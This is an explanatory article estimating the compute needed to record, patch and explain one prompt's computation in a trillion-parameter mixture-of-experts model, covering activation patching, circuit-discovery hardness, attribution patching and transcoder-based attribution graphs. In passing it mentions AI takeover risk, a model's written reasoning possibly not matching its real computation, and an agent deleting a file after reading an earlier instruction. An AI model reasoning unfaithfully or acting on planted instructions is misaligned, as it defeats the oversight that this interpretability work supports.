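# The cost of tracing one prompt through a trillion-parameter language model

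## What a trillion-parameter model computes for one prompt

A large language model takes in a prompt, does a very large number of small calculations on it, and predicts what text comes next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how those calculations lead to that prediction. The field is young, and the models it studies keep growing. The biggest now contain more than a trillion adjustable numbers. Developers also replace their models often, which raises the question of whether tracing every step of the calculation for a single prompt in such a large model could take longer than the model stays in service.

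The question matters in practice because inspecting a model's internals is most useful while the model is still in use. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the published version of three lectures that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in Toronto, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, a comment on those lectures, argues that people need to be able to read what goes on inside a model whether the risk is high or low. Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people can steer AI progress but not stop it. If he is right, a slow inspection method will tend to be applied to models that are already old.

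Tracing can mean saving the numbers the model computes, finding out which of them caused the answer, or explaining the result in words a person can follow. These jobs take enormously different amounts of time, so whether the method is slow depends on which one is meant. Understanding why they differ requires a rough idea of what the model does.

### From text to prediction

A fixed routine first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model then uses a table to replace each token with a long list of numbers. It does arithmetic on these lists and, in the last step, converts the list at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Those scores are the prediction of the next token, and one run from the input tokens to the scores is called a forward pass. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass, so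 an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes. Strictly, tracing one prompt means tracing only the first pass.

A stack of layers connects the table to the scores. The list of numbers at each token works as a running sum. Each layer reads the current sum, computes a correction and adds it, and the next layer reads the new sum. A layer can't erase what an earlier one added, though it can add something that cancels it. Signals are hard to trace because layer 40, for example, can directly use what layer 3 added. In a stack of 61 layers, a signal can pass through or bypass each one, which gives 2⁶¹, or about 2.3 quintillion, possible routes from bottom to top at a single token. Most of these routes presumably carry almost no signal, but nobody can tell which ones from the design alone.

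Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. In the prompt "The capital of the country whose largest city is Lagos is", the model makes its prediction at the last word, "is", but the useful information is a token or so earlier, at "Lagos". Each layer has dozens of attention heads working in parallel. A head computes three short lists of numbers from each token's running sum, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of each earlier token *j*, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score *s*ᵢⱼ. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ), and mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. If the weight on "Lagos" is large, the head adds to the running sum at "is" mostly what it extracted from "Lagos".

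The second part is the feed-forward layer, which handles each token separately. It consists of neurons. In the variety that most recent models use, a neuron has three fixed lists of numbers, *w*, *v* and *u*. It multiplies the running sum *x* with *w* and with *v*, puts the first result through a function *g* that pushes most negative values towards zero, and multiplies the two together:

activation = *g*(*w* · *x*) × (*v* · *x*)

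That number is the neuron's activation for that token. The layer then multiplies the list *u* by the activation and adds the result to the running sum. So *w* and *v* determine what the neuron responds to, and its contribution is always a multiple of *u*.

The fixed numbers in all these lists, and in the table and the attention heads, are the parameters. An explainer from IBM likens GPT-3, the 2020 model that the first ChatGPT ran on, to 577 spreadsheets in a fixed order, with one small number in each cell, typically between −1 and 1. Training sets these numbers, and they no longer change by the time the developer releases the model. The model computes its activations afresh for every prompt. Someone who has all the parameters therefore has the whole model, but doesn't yet know what it computed for a particular prompt, such as a question about Lagos.

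A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Very large models mostly avoid this by using a mixture of experts, which divides the neurons of a feed-forward layer into many separate groups called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token. The other experts' parameters are not used for that token, though they may be used for the next. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), part of a growing theoretical literature on these models, cites as background GShard (Lepikhin et al., 2021), whose subtitle includes the term "conditional computation".

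Model names often include both the total and the active parameter counts. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its Korean-built model as 250B-A15B, meaning that it has 250 billion parameters in total, of which 15 billion are active for any one token. The report lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model it uses for comparison, at 1.6 trillion parameters in total. The active count matters for how much compute a prompt takes, while the total matters for how much there is to understand in the whole model.

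### Recording, testing and explaining

Recording means saving the activations of a forward pass. The computer already produces these numbers, so saving them requires only some extra code and storage. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a study of a handful of mouse neurons can take five years, whereas billions of neural signals from an artificial network are available within minutes. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on recent interpretability work, even describes having "perfect information" about the inside of a network, but adds that much work remains before the information is useful.

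A recording is hard to interpret partly because it contains everything that happened without showing what affected the answer. Bau separates the question of what information a network's activations contain from the question of what the network uses that information for. In the recording of the Lagos prompt, a researcher might find that they can reliably read "Nigeria" from activations at layer 20. That would not establish that the model used "Nigeria" to reach "Abuja". It could have reached the answer another way, without any later layer using the information about Nigeria.

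To settle that, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which researchers record the activations of some component on one prompt and insert them into the model's run on a second prompt. This technique is called activation patching. In the example, they could record the same components on "The capital of the country whose largest city is Karachi is", substitute those activations for the originals in the Lagos run, and see whether the prediction shifts from Abuja towards Islamabad. If it does, the components helped cause the answer. A full causal trace would use such interventions to show how every internal step of a forward pass contributed to the output. Each intervention requires the model to redo at least part of the pass, and there are a great many candidates to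 test.

A successful intervention also doesn't always identify a single location. Quanta Magazine reports that even when researchers have strong evidence that a concept is located in one part of a model, they can sometimes change the model's knowledge of it by altering a different part. One possible reason is that several layers can contribute to the same result through the running sum, so editing any of them may be enough to change the output. Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change the answer to a given prompt without showing that the model ordinarily gets the answer from there.

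Even someone who had all the causal facts would have only a list of numbers and influences, not an explanation. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, also contained numbers and generated many more when it ran. Yet its engineers could have accounted for every one of them, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues for the dangers of advanced AI. They had put the numbers there for a purpose, whereas nobody chose a language model's parameters individually, so no designer can explain what each one is for. The same page gives a guess that interpretability is somewhere between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be for the big problems in AI. The width of that range suggests that there is little to base a guess on, although few people in the field would dispute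 that interpretability has far to go.

When researchers collected the texts or images that most strongly activate a given neuron, they often found a jumble rather than a single concept such as red sports cars. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* sketches the standard explanation, which is that concepts correspond to combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 active together could mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A layer of 20,000 neurons has about 200 million pairs, so it could in principle hold far more concepts than it has neurons, but no neuron would have a meaning by itself. On this view, even a complete recording of the neurons' activity is in the wrong units, and an interpreter must first convert it into better ones.

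That account is now in dispute. In the autumn of 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that much of the jumble came from poor tools, small models and an expectation that neurons would match human nouns. Hyperdimensional retells his best example, a neuron in an image model that researchers had long cited because it responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata looked again and concluded that it responds to V-shapes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes him as saying that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. In the same quotation, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the neuron units he counted have one main function. Mowshowitz thinks the work is good but the excitement about it excessive, and he warns against treating the 90% as a direct improvement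 on an earlier figure of 1.7%.

If the claim holds up, explanation would take much less work, because the neuron activations in a recording would already be in usable units. Causal testing would benefit less, because knowing that a neuron mainly deals with V-shapes or West African cities does not show whether it affected this particular answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In his conversation with Mounk, Bau says this text is worth reading but is one more output of the network. Training rewards correct answers and discourages offensive or embarrassing text, but neither guarantees that the written reasoning matches the computation. A model may use English words with meanings of its own, or do computation that doesn't appear in the text. The written reasoning can suggest what to look for in a trace, but someone still has to run the trace to check it.

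### The example: 100 tokens in a model shaped like Kimi K2

Putting figures on this requires a specific model and prompt. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example because its parameters are public and interpretability researchers have already worked on it at full size. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes the engineering needed to run Goodfire's tools on Kimi K2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering.

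The example prompt has 100 tokens, about a paragraph. The model has 61 layers, and its running sum is a list of 7,168 numbers per token. In each layer, the router picks eight of 384 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert brings the number active to nine. Each expert has 2,048 neurons. These figures are assumptions that closely follow K2's, and small differences from the real model would change the totals only slightly.

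A neuron in such a model has three lists of 7,168 parameters, or 21,504, so an expert with 2,048 neurons has about 44 million. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts have 1.03 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model's parameters. The nine active experts per layer have about 24 billion across all layers. Attention and the vocabulary tables add about 8 billion, for a total of 32 billion active parameters per token.

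The model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The prompt therefore requires 32 billion parameters × 100 tokens, or 3.2 trillion multiply-adds. A person doing one every second would finish in about 100,000 years. A modern accelerator chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, takes 0.016 seconds. These figures leave out the scores that attention computes between pairs of tokens. But 100 tokens form only 5,050 pairs (each token with itself and those before it), so with 64 heads per layer the scores add roughly 0.2% to the work. The number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, so in a prompt of 100,000 tokens the scores would account for more than half of the work.

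Under the same assumptions, the model computes 61 layers × 9 experts × 2,048 neurons × 100 tokens, or about 112 million neuron activations. At two bytes each, a common precision, they occupy roughly 225 megabytes. A dense trillion-parameter model would use all its parameters on every token. It could have many shapes, but the simplest to picture is the same model with every expert switched on.

| For a prompt of 100 tokens | Mixture of experts | Every expert switched on |
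|---|---|---|
| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Multiply-adds | 3.2 trillion | about 100 trillion |
| Time at one per second | about 100,000 years | about 3.2 million years |
| Computing time on one chip | 0.016 seconds | about 0.5 seconds |
| Neuron activations | 112 million | 4.8 billion |
| Storage for them | 225 megabytes | 9.6 gigabytes |

The saving in the middle column applies to each token, not to the whole prompt, because different tokens go to different experts. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently, the chance that a given expert received none of the 100 tokens would be (376/384)¹⁰⁰, or about 12%. The prompt would therefore use about 88% of the experts in each layer, even though each token uses only about 2%. Real routers spread tokens less evenly, and a prompt that sticks to one subject may use fewer experts. Still, tracing a paragraph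 will probably require studying much more than a small part of the model.

The 0.016-second estimate is also too low because no single chip holds the model. At one byte per parameter, the example model takes up about a terabyte, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Fetching the parameters from memory also takes longer than multiplying them. A chip that reads three terabytes a second would need about 0.3 seconds to read the experts that the prompt uses. Several chips share that work, but they lose some time passing results to each other. The whole pass realistically takes a fraction of a second.

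Besides the neurons, a recording can include the running sum after both parts of every layer, which takes another 175 megabytes, and the attention weights for all heads and all pairs of tokens, which take about 39. The total is around 440 megabytes, so a one-terabyte disk would hold more than two thousand such recordings. The recording is complete without the 3.2 trillion individual products, which would fill 6.4 terabytes, because each product is a fixed parameter multiplied by a number that the recording already contains or that a short calculation can recover.

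Even a larger model would need little computing time for one short prompt. Moonshot's successor model, Kimi K3, came out in 2026 and reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* cites its technical report under the title "Open frontier intelligence". Kimi K3 is also a mixture of experts, but even if every parameter were active for every token, 100 tokens would take 280 trillion multiply-adds, or 1.4 seconds of computing on the same chip.

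Prompt length is the more serious complication. Neuron activations grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so a session of 100,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a model that operates software for a user, would produce 225 gigabytes of them. The attention weights would take up about 39 terabytes, so researchers would do better to recompute them when needed than to store them all. The storage would be affordable for an organisation that can run the model.

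Goodfire stresses a different expense, the skilled engineering needed to get interpretability tools working on a model this large. Early work in the field used a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which fits on any chip. The example model has 48 million neurons, nearly 94,000 times as many, spread across many chips, and its routers send different tokens to different parts of the model. Engineers have to adapt the tools once for each type of model, not for each prompt. Tracing also requires access to the model. Anyone with enough hardware can record a model with public parameters, but only the developer, or someone the developer lets in, can record a closed one.

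With those things in place, the recording itself takes about four millionths of a GPU-hour, the work that one accelerator chip does in an hour. Even if 16 chips spent a whole second on the prompt, the total would be under 0.005 GPU-hours. Recording what a model does with a paragraph of text is therefore quick enough to finish before any model's retirement, the date on which its developer stops serving it.

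## Testing each step by changing it

Recording the 100-token prompt takes a fraction of a second, but researchers have to change the recorded numbers and run the model again to find out which ones mattered. One such test takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass. The total grows with the number of tests, which depends on how finely researchers divide the model and whether they change its parts one at a time or in combination.

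### One replaced value

Suppose the paragraph ends with the Lagos sentence from earlier and the model predicts "Abuja". In activation patching, the researcher first does a clean run on the original paragraph and saves the activations and final scores. The researcher then does a contrasting run with "Lagos" changed to "Karachi", and the model predicts "Islamabad". The two versions should have the same number of tokens so that each position in one matches a position in the other.

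In the third run the model processes the Lagos paragraph again. This time the researcher picks one place, say a single neuron in layer 20 at the token "Lagos", and overwrites its activation with the value from the Karachi run. Every later layer then computes with the replaced number as if it belonged there. The researcher compares the new scores with the old ones, usually through a difference such as

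*D* = score of "Abuja" − score of "Islamabad"

effect = (*D* clean − *D* patched) / (*D* clean − *D* contrasting)

An effect of 0 means the replacement did nothing, and 1 means it moved the model all the way to the Karachi answer. If *D* is 6 in the clean run, −5 in the contrasting run and 3.8 in the patched run, the effect is 2.2/11, or 0.2, which would be large for one neuron in a very large model.

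The choice of contrast limits what the test can detect. A neuron that responds to questions about capitals has much the same value in both runs, so swapping it has almost no effect, even if the model could not have produced "Abuja" without it. To detect that neuron, the researcher needs another contrast, such as a question about the country's currency, and has to repeat all the tests. Setting the activation to zero needs no second prompt, but the neuron may rarely be zero in that context, and later layers may then react to the unusual value rather than to the missing information.

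In a mixture of experts, the router may send "Karachi" to different experts than "Lagos", so the neuron may have no value in the contrasting run. The researcher can still compute one by running the unused expert on Karachi's running sum. Replacing the neuron's value, even with one only slightly different, can also make a later router choose another expert, which switches thousands of neurons on or off.

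Individual neurons sometimes have large effects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines questions about American state capitals, such as a prompt that mentions Dallas and has the right answer Austin. The experiment scaled the activation of a single neuron by factors from 0 to 2 and tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. In most of the examples, this made the state ("Texas") the top answer instead of the capital ("Austin"). The neuron was chosen for having the highest estimated influence in a group associated with naming capitals, based on estimates from a method that takes less computation.

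### From single neurons to subsets

An exhaustive search tests everything instead of relying on such estimates. A pass on the example prompt takes 6.4 trillion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately, or 0.016 seconds on one chip. The full search takes that time multiplied by the number of tests.

| What researchers change in each test | Number of tests | Computing time before savings |
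|---|---|---|
| The running sum after one layer, at one token | 6,100 | under 2 minutes |
| The output of one active expert, at one token | 54,900 | 15 minutes |
| The output of one attention head, at one token | 390,400 | 1.7 GPU-hours |
| One neuron, at one token | 112 million | 500 GPU-hours |
| Two connected neurons | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 million GPU-years |
| Any subset of neurons | 2 to the power of 112 million | not achievable |

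Few of these tests require a full pass. Changing a neuron in layer 40 leaves the first 39 layers as they were, and changing it at token 70 can't affect the first 69 tokens, because each token's computation uses only that token and earlier ones. The computer can reuse those values from the saved clean run. On average it must recompute half the layers for half the tokens, so a test takes about a quarter of a pass, and the 500 GPU-hours for single neurons fall to 125. A thousand GPUs would finish in under eight minutes, for $250 at an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour.

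The assumed speed is also more realistic here than for a single prompt, because the chips can process many patched copies at once and fetch each parameter from memory only once for all of them. Even at a tenth of that speed, the work would take 1,250 GPU-hours, which is little for a company that trains such models. Testing every neuron once on a short prompt is therefore easy to finish while the model is in service. A dense version of the model, with every expert switched on, would have 4.8 billion activations to test, and each pass would be slower. Testing them all would take nearly 80 GPU-years without the savings, or about a week on a thousand chips with them.

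When researchers change one neuron, the same pass gives both the effect on the answer and the new value of every neuron in later layers, so 112 million passes are enough to measure how each neuron influences all those after it. Storing the results would take about six petabytes. These passes don't measure the effect of changing two neurons together, which may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

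One neuron can influence another only if the second is in a later layer and at the same token or a later one. That leaves 61 × 60 / 2 = 1,830 pairs of layers and 5,050 pairs of tokens. Each combination has 18,432², or about 340 million, pairs of neurons, for a total of 3.1 × 10¹⁵. Testing them all for one paragraph, with one pass per pair, would take about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4, so the tests would take as much computing as about 40 such training runs.

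Reusing earlier results saves more computation when researchers test pairs of neurons. They could save the run in which they changed the first neuron, add the second change and recompute only what comes after it, which is on average about a ninth of the pass. The tests would then take about 180,000 GPU-years, or nearly two years on 100,000 chips. Even when two neurons can't influence each other, usually because the one in the later layer is at an earlier token, their effects can still combine in later layers. Including all such pairs would roughly double the number of tests.

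Some effects may depend on combinations of more than two neurons. The number of possible subsets of 112 million neurons has about 34 million digits, so even much faster chips could not test them all.

Long prompts take a lot of compute to test even without combinations. In an agent session of 100,000 tokens, the model computes 112 billion neuron activations, and one pass takes about 47 seconds of a chip's time, most of it on attention between pairs of tokens. Testing each activation once would take about 168,000 GPU-years. That is about three million times the GPU time needed for the paragraph, though the session is only a thousand times as long. Reuse saves a smaller fraction than before, since every recomputed token still attends to all the text before it, and reduces the total to around 51,000 GPU-years. That is 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, somewhat more than the estimate for training Grok 4.

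A researcher who wants to know why an agent deleted a file is unlikely to test every token of the session. Testing only the last 100 tokens reduces the compute to about 600 GPU-hours, but the cause may lie earlier, for instance in an instruction the agent read 80,000 tokens before. Testing whole layers or stretches of text first could find the right region, unless effects within it cancel each other out.

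### Backup parts and joint effects

Testing every neuron one at a time can still miss the cause of an answer. Suppose two neurons both signal "Nigeria", and either one is enough for the later layers to arrive at "Abuja". If a researcher replaces only one of them, the answer stays the same, so each neuron gets a measured effect of zero. A researcher who then discards every neuron with no effect will discard both of the neurons that led to the answer.

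In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as responsible, including a few that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled those few, other heads that had contributed little took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%.

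The model may also need two neurons together. Replacing either one then destroys the answer, so each gets the full effect of 1, and their effects add up to 2 when the total to explain is only 1. Researchers can tell this case from the backup case, where either neuron is enough, by patching in the opposite direction, inserting values from the Lagos run into the Karachi run. Restoring one neuron brings "Abuja" back in the backup case but has no effect if the model needs both.

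Patching in both directions doubles the computation, which is manageable, but it only settles simple cases. Suppose the model needs any three of five neurons to produce the answer. Replacing one in the clean run leaves four, so the model still gives the answer. Restoring one in the contrasting run provides only one, so the model still doesn't give it. Testing neurons one at a time therefore misses all five in both directions.

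Many weak contributors are just as hard to detect. Models usually compute with two-byte numbers, which hold about three significant digits, so the influence of one neuron among 112 million can be lost in rounding even when ten thousand such neurons together determine the answer. Higher precision would help, but it would make each pass slower.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has raised a related objection to the claim that most neurons are readable one by one, which is that a neuron can play a different role when it fires together with others. His deliberately silly example, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. The objection is sound, but it is a bigger problem for explaining a whole model than for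 tracing one prompt. A trace only has to cover the combinations that occur on that prompt, though by the arithmetic above, those are already too many to test.

### What the hardness proofs rule out

Researchers often look for a circuit, the subset of parts that carries out a behaviour, and they prefer a small one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) examined many versions of this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, they proved that for a large share of these versions no method can be both fast and always right, even if it avoids testing every subset.

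One version of the circuit-finding problem studied by Adolfi and colleagues closely resembles activation patching. The task is to take a network, some inputs and a size limit, and find a set of neurons within that limit whose patching produces the desired change in the output. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in a reasonable time. A fast method would also solve thousands of other problems for which people have sought fast methods for decades without success. Requiring the circuit to work for every possible input doesn't make the problem any easier. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't generally help either, because Adolfi and colleagues show that several kinds of approximation are also intractable.

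These worst-case results mean that any fast method will fail on some networks, but those networks may look nothing like the ones that training produces. Finding the shortest delivery route is also hard in the worst case, yet delivery companies still find good routes. The proofs cover plain feed-forward networks, which are one component of a language model. Adding attention is unlikely to make the general problem easier, but a particular trained model may well have regularities that a search can exploit.

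The proofs also don't rule out easier tasks. Researchers can still test every neuron once, because the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. They can also find a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't work without. To do this, they could put the neurons in any order and repeatedly halve the range in which the behaviour breaks down, which takes about 27 tests for 112 million neurons. The resulting circuit might contain millions of useless neurons, so it would not explain much. More recent work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness proofs rule out a method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly in every network.

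### Cheaper searches

Even early automated searches lacked such guarantees. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between a model's parts. It patches each connection in turn and permanently removes it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. On GPT-2 small, in a task that involved comparing years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. The result can depend on the order of the tests. If either of two connections can do the same job, ACDC may remove the first because the second is still there, and the finished circuit then doesn't show that the model had a backup.

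ACDC still needs a pass for nearly every connection. Attribution patching replaces all those passes with an estimate based on the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount:

effect on *D* ≈ (*a* contrasting − *a* clean) × ∂*D*/∂*a*

Here *a* is the activation, and the last term is the slope of *D* with respect to *a* in the clean run. A backward pass, which developers also use in training, computes this slope for every activation at once and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The clean and contrasting runs bring the total to the equivalent of four forward passes. For the example prompt, that is 0.064 seconds of computing time for 112 million estimates, about 28 million times less than the exhaustive search would take before savings.

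The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two values, which is often untrue of attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the score for "Lagos" is 7 higher than the other token's, which gives "Lagos" a weight of 0.999. The weight is so close to its maximum that a tiny change in the score barely moves it. If the contrasting run lowers the score by 12, we would estimate from the gradient that the weight falls to about 0.99, but it actually falls to 0.007. An attribution map would show almost no effect where patching shows a large one.

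Cancellation causes other misses. If a component raises the score of "Abuja" along one route and lowers it along another, the two slopes may almost cancel out, and a modest error in either can hide a real effect. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed both problems in 2024 with a method called AtP*. It recomputes the attention weights properly when a query or key changes, and it repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at different layers, so that routes that cancel in one calculation no longer cancel in another. They also provided a statistical check on how likely the method is to miss large effects. They worked with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

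In a mixture of experts, the gradient also doesn't account for a router switching experts, because a tiny change in the score normally leaves the same eight selected. Like ordinary single tests, it doesn't reveal backups either. The estimates are best used to draw up a shortlist of neurons to patch. Checking the top 10,000 on the example prompt would take under three minutes of computing. Patching removes neurons whose estimates were too high, but it misses those whose estimates were wrongly near zero, because they never make the shortlist.

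Shortlists of neurons also need a comparison. The LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* ranked neurons by this kind of product and found a small group with a disproportionate influence on the next token. A commenter objected that one would expect such a group even if the neurons were random, especially after sorting them by gradient. A large effect shows that the sorting worked, but it is little evidence about whether the model's computation is concentrated in a few identifiable places.

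Some researchers don't use the gradient either. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, analysed ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They count each attention head's contribution from each token to each later token as a separate connection, which gives 5,022,103 connections for a 100-token input and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The same count for the example model gives about 19.4 million. They say activation patching is infeasible for finding all the relevant connections, so they use a single pass to score each one by its size relative to the others that feed into the same point.

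Patching five million connections in a 14-billion-parameter model would take about ten GPU-hours at the chip speed assumed here, so "infeasible" seems too strong for one prompt. But Kervadec and colleagues wanted traces for thousands of text sequences in each of ten models, which would have taken tens of thousands of GPU-hours with exhaustive patching. Their score makes a large contribution look important even if a later layer cancels it. They therefore test whole sets of connections by switching off the rest, and report that about a thousandth of the connections is enough to recover the most likely next token. If large models behave similarly, most of an exhaustive search would test connections that hardly matter for that token, although a sufficient set may still leave out backups.

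Researchers have made targeted interventions in much larger models than they have tested exhaustively. To test whether models can detect changes to their own internal states, they have steered Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 405 and 235 billion parameters, by adding patterns that represent chosen concepts to the models' activations. These experiments change a model at selected places but don't search it for causes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* mentions that Goodfire has extracted activations from a trillion-parameter model, which means recording the activations rather than patching them.

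### A sweep of every neuron

The Neuron Persona Library is a public collection of a small model's replies to "Who are you?", each recorded while one of the model's neurons was pushed up or down. It covers both directions for all 442,368 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, for a total of 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them, nearly 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

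The model seems to have been Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, because its 36 layers of 12,288 neurons make exactly 442,368. The sweep must have taken little computation. If the question and its surrounding instructions take 20 tokens and the average reply 60, it needs about 10¹⁸ operations, or less than one GPU-hour at full speed. Generating text token by token uses chips inefficiently, so ten or twenty GPU-hours is a safer guess.

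Unlike the sweep, a causal trace of the same question would test each neuron separately at each token, using values from a contrasting prompt, to find out what produced the normal answer. For 20 tokens, this would take about 9 million tests and two GPU-hours without optimizations, which a hobbyist could manage. The library shows what happens when a neuron takes a value that the question would not normally give it. A neuron that makes the model talk like a pirate when pushed may therefore have played no part in its usual reply. Pushing down a neuron that did play a part may also have no visible effect, because other parts of the model may compensate.

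Strong pushes also disturb a model in unspecific ways. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, looked for a neuron that would make a chat character more distant, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. They set the size of the push with the formula

change in activation = *d* × *m* / ‖*u*‖

where *u* is the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the running sum, ‖*u*‖ is its length, *m* is the typical length of the running sum after that layer, and *d* is the dose. With a dose of 0.3, the push adds a vector 30% as long as a typical running sum, whichever neuron it goes through.

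At that dose, one of three AI raters gave the replies an average distance of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.17 for the untouched model. Pushing each of three random neurons in the same layer gave averages of 1.50 to 1.83. The chosen neuron had a larger effect, but a random one could produce up to about two fifths of the increase. Chawla and Dhiman also found that their neuron had a larger effect when the model was playing a character than on ordinary assistant tasks, and they warn that many published methods for steering single neurons have turned out to be fragile or unspecific. Similar checks would be needed to tell which of the library's 34,220 personas are specific to the neuron pushed and which the model tends to produce after any hard push. The sweep could also miss a neuron that matters only in other conversations.

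## Building an attribution graph

Testing every neuron on the example prompt produces either 112 million separate effects or six petabytes of influences between neurons, and both are too much for anyone to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a method that replaces the neurons with fewer, more readable units, a few hundred per token. Researchers then draw a diagram, called an attribution graph, of how these units influence one another and the answer. The method requires one large training run per model, then some machine time for every prompt.

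### Translating neurons into features

The new units are features. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept, such as "Texas" or "the next word is a capital city". To find features, researchers train a separate network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature in it has a list of numbers for reading, the encoder, and at least one list for writing, the decoder. The transcoder multiplies the running sum *x* with the encoder and applies a threshold:

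activation = encoder · *x* if that is above the feature's threshold, and 0 otherwise

The feature then contributes its decoder multiplied by its activation, much as a neuron contributes a multiple of *u*. An ordinary transcoder approximates a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the running sum at one layer but has a separate decoder for that layer and for each later layer. The transcoder approximates the feed-forward output at layer 40 by adding up the contributions to that layer from all the features in layers 1 to 40.

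Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

loss = squared difference between the real and the imitated layer outputs + λ × a penalty for active features

The penalty drives most activations to zero, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. For a small research model with 18 layers, they trained one with 10 million features and an average of 88 active. At Haiku's rate, the 100-token example prompt would produce about 23,500 feature activations, nearly 5,000 times fewer than the 112 million neuron activations. The normalised error of the imitation was 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for the small model.

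Features that write to many layers also shorten the graph. Models often repeat an operation over several layers, which strengthens the same information so that later additions don't obscure it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the small model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", written in a compact notation, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer, and the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but it may hide steps the real model takes.

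### Making one prompt linear

A replacement model is a copy of the original in which the transcoder stands in for the feed-forward layers. When run by itself, it drifts from the original because each layer's errors feed into the next. With the best transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. Those cases were fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

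A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it to each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between the real feed-forward layer's output and the transcoder's for every layer and token. They add this difference back as a fixed correction, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run, along with the divisors that rescale the running sum before each part of the model processes it. The graph therefore can't explain the attention weights.

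The adjusted copy reproduces the original model's output exactly on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way, because the corrections would produce it even with a bad transcoder.

Freezing removes the curvature that made attribution patching misjudge attention. The direct influence of one feature on another is now linear, and researchers can compute it exactly for the adjusted copy. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in a later layer,

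*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

*w*(*s*→*t*) = Σ decoder(*s*, ℓ)ᵀ · *J*(ℓ→*t*) · encoder(*t*)

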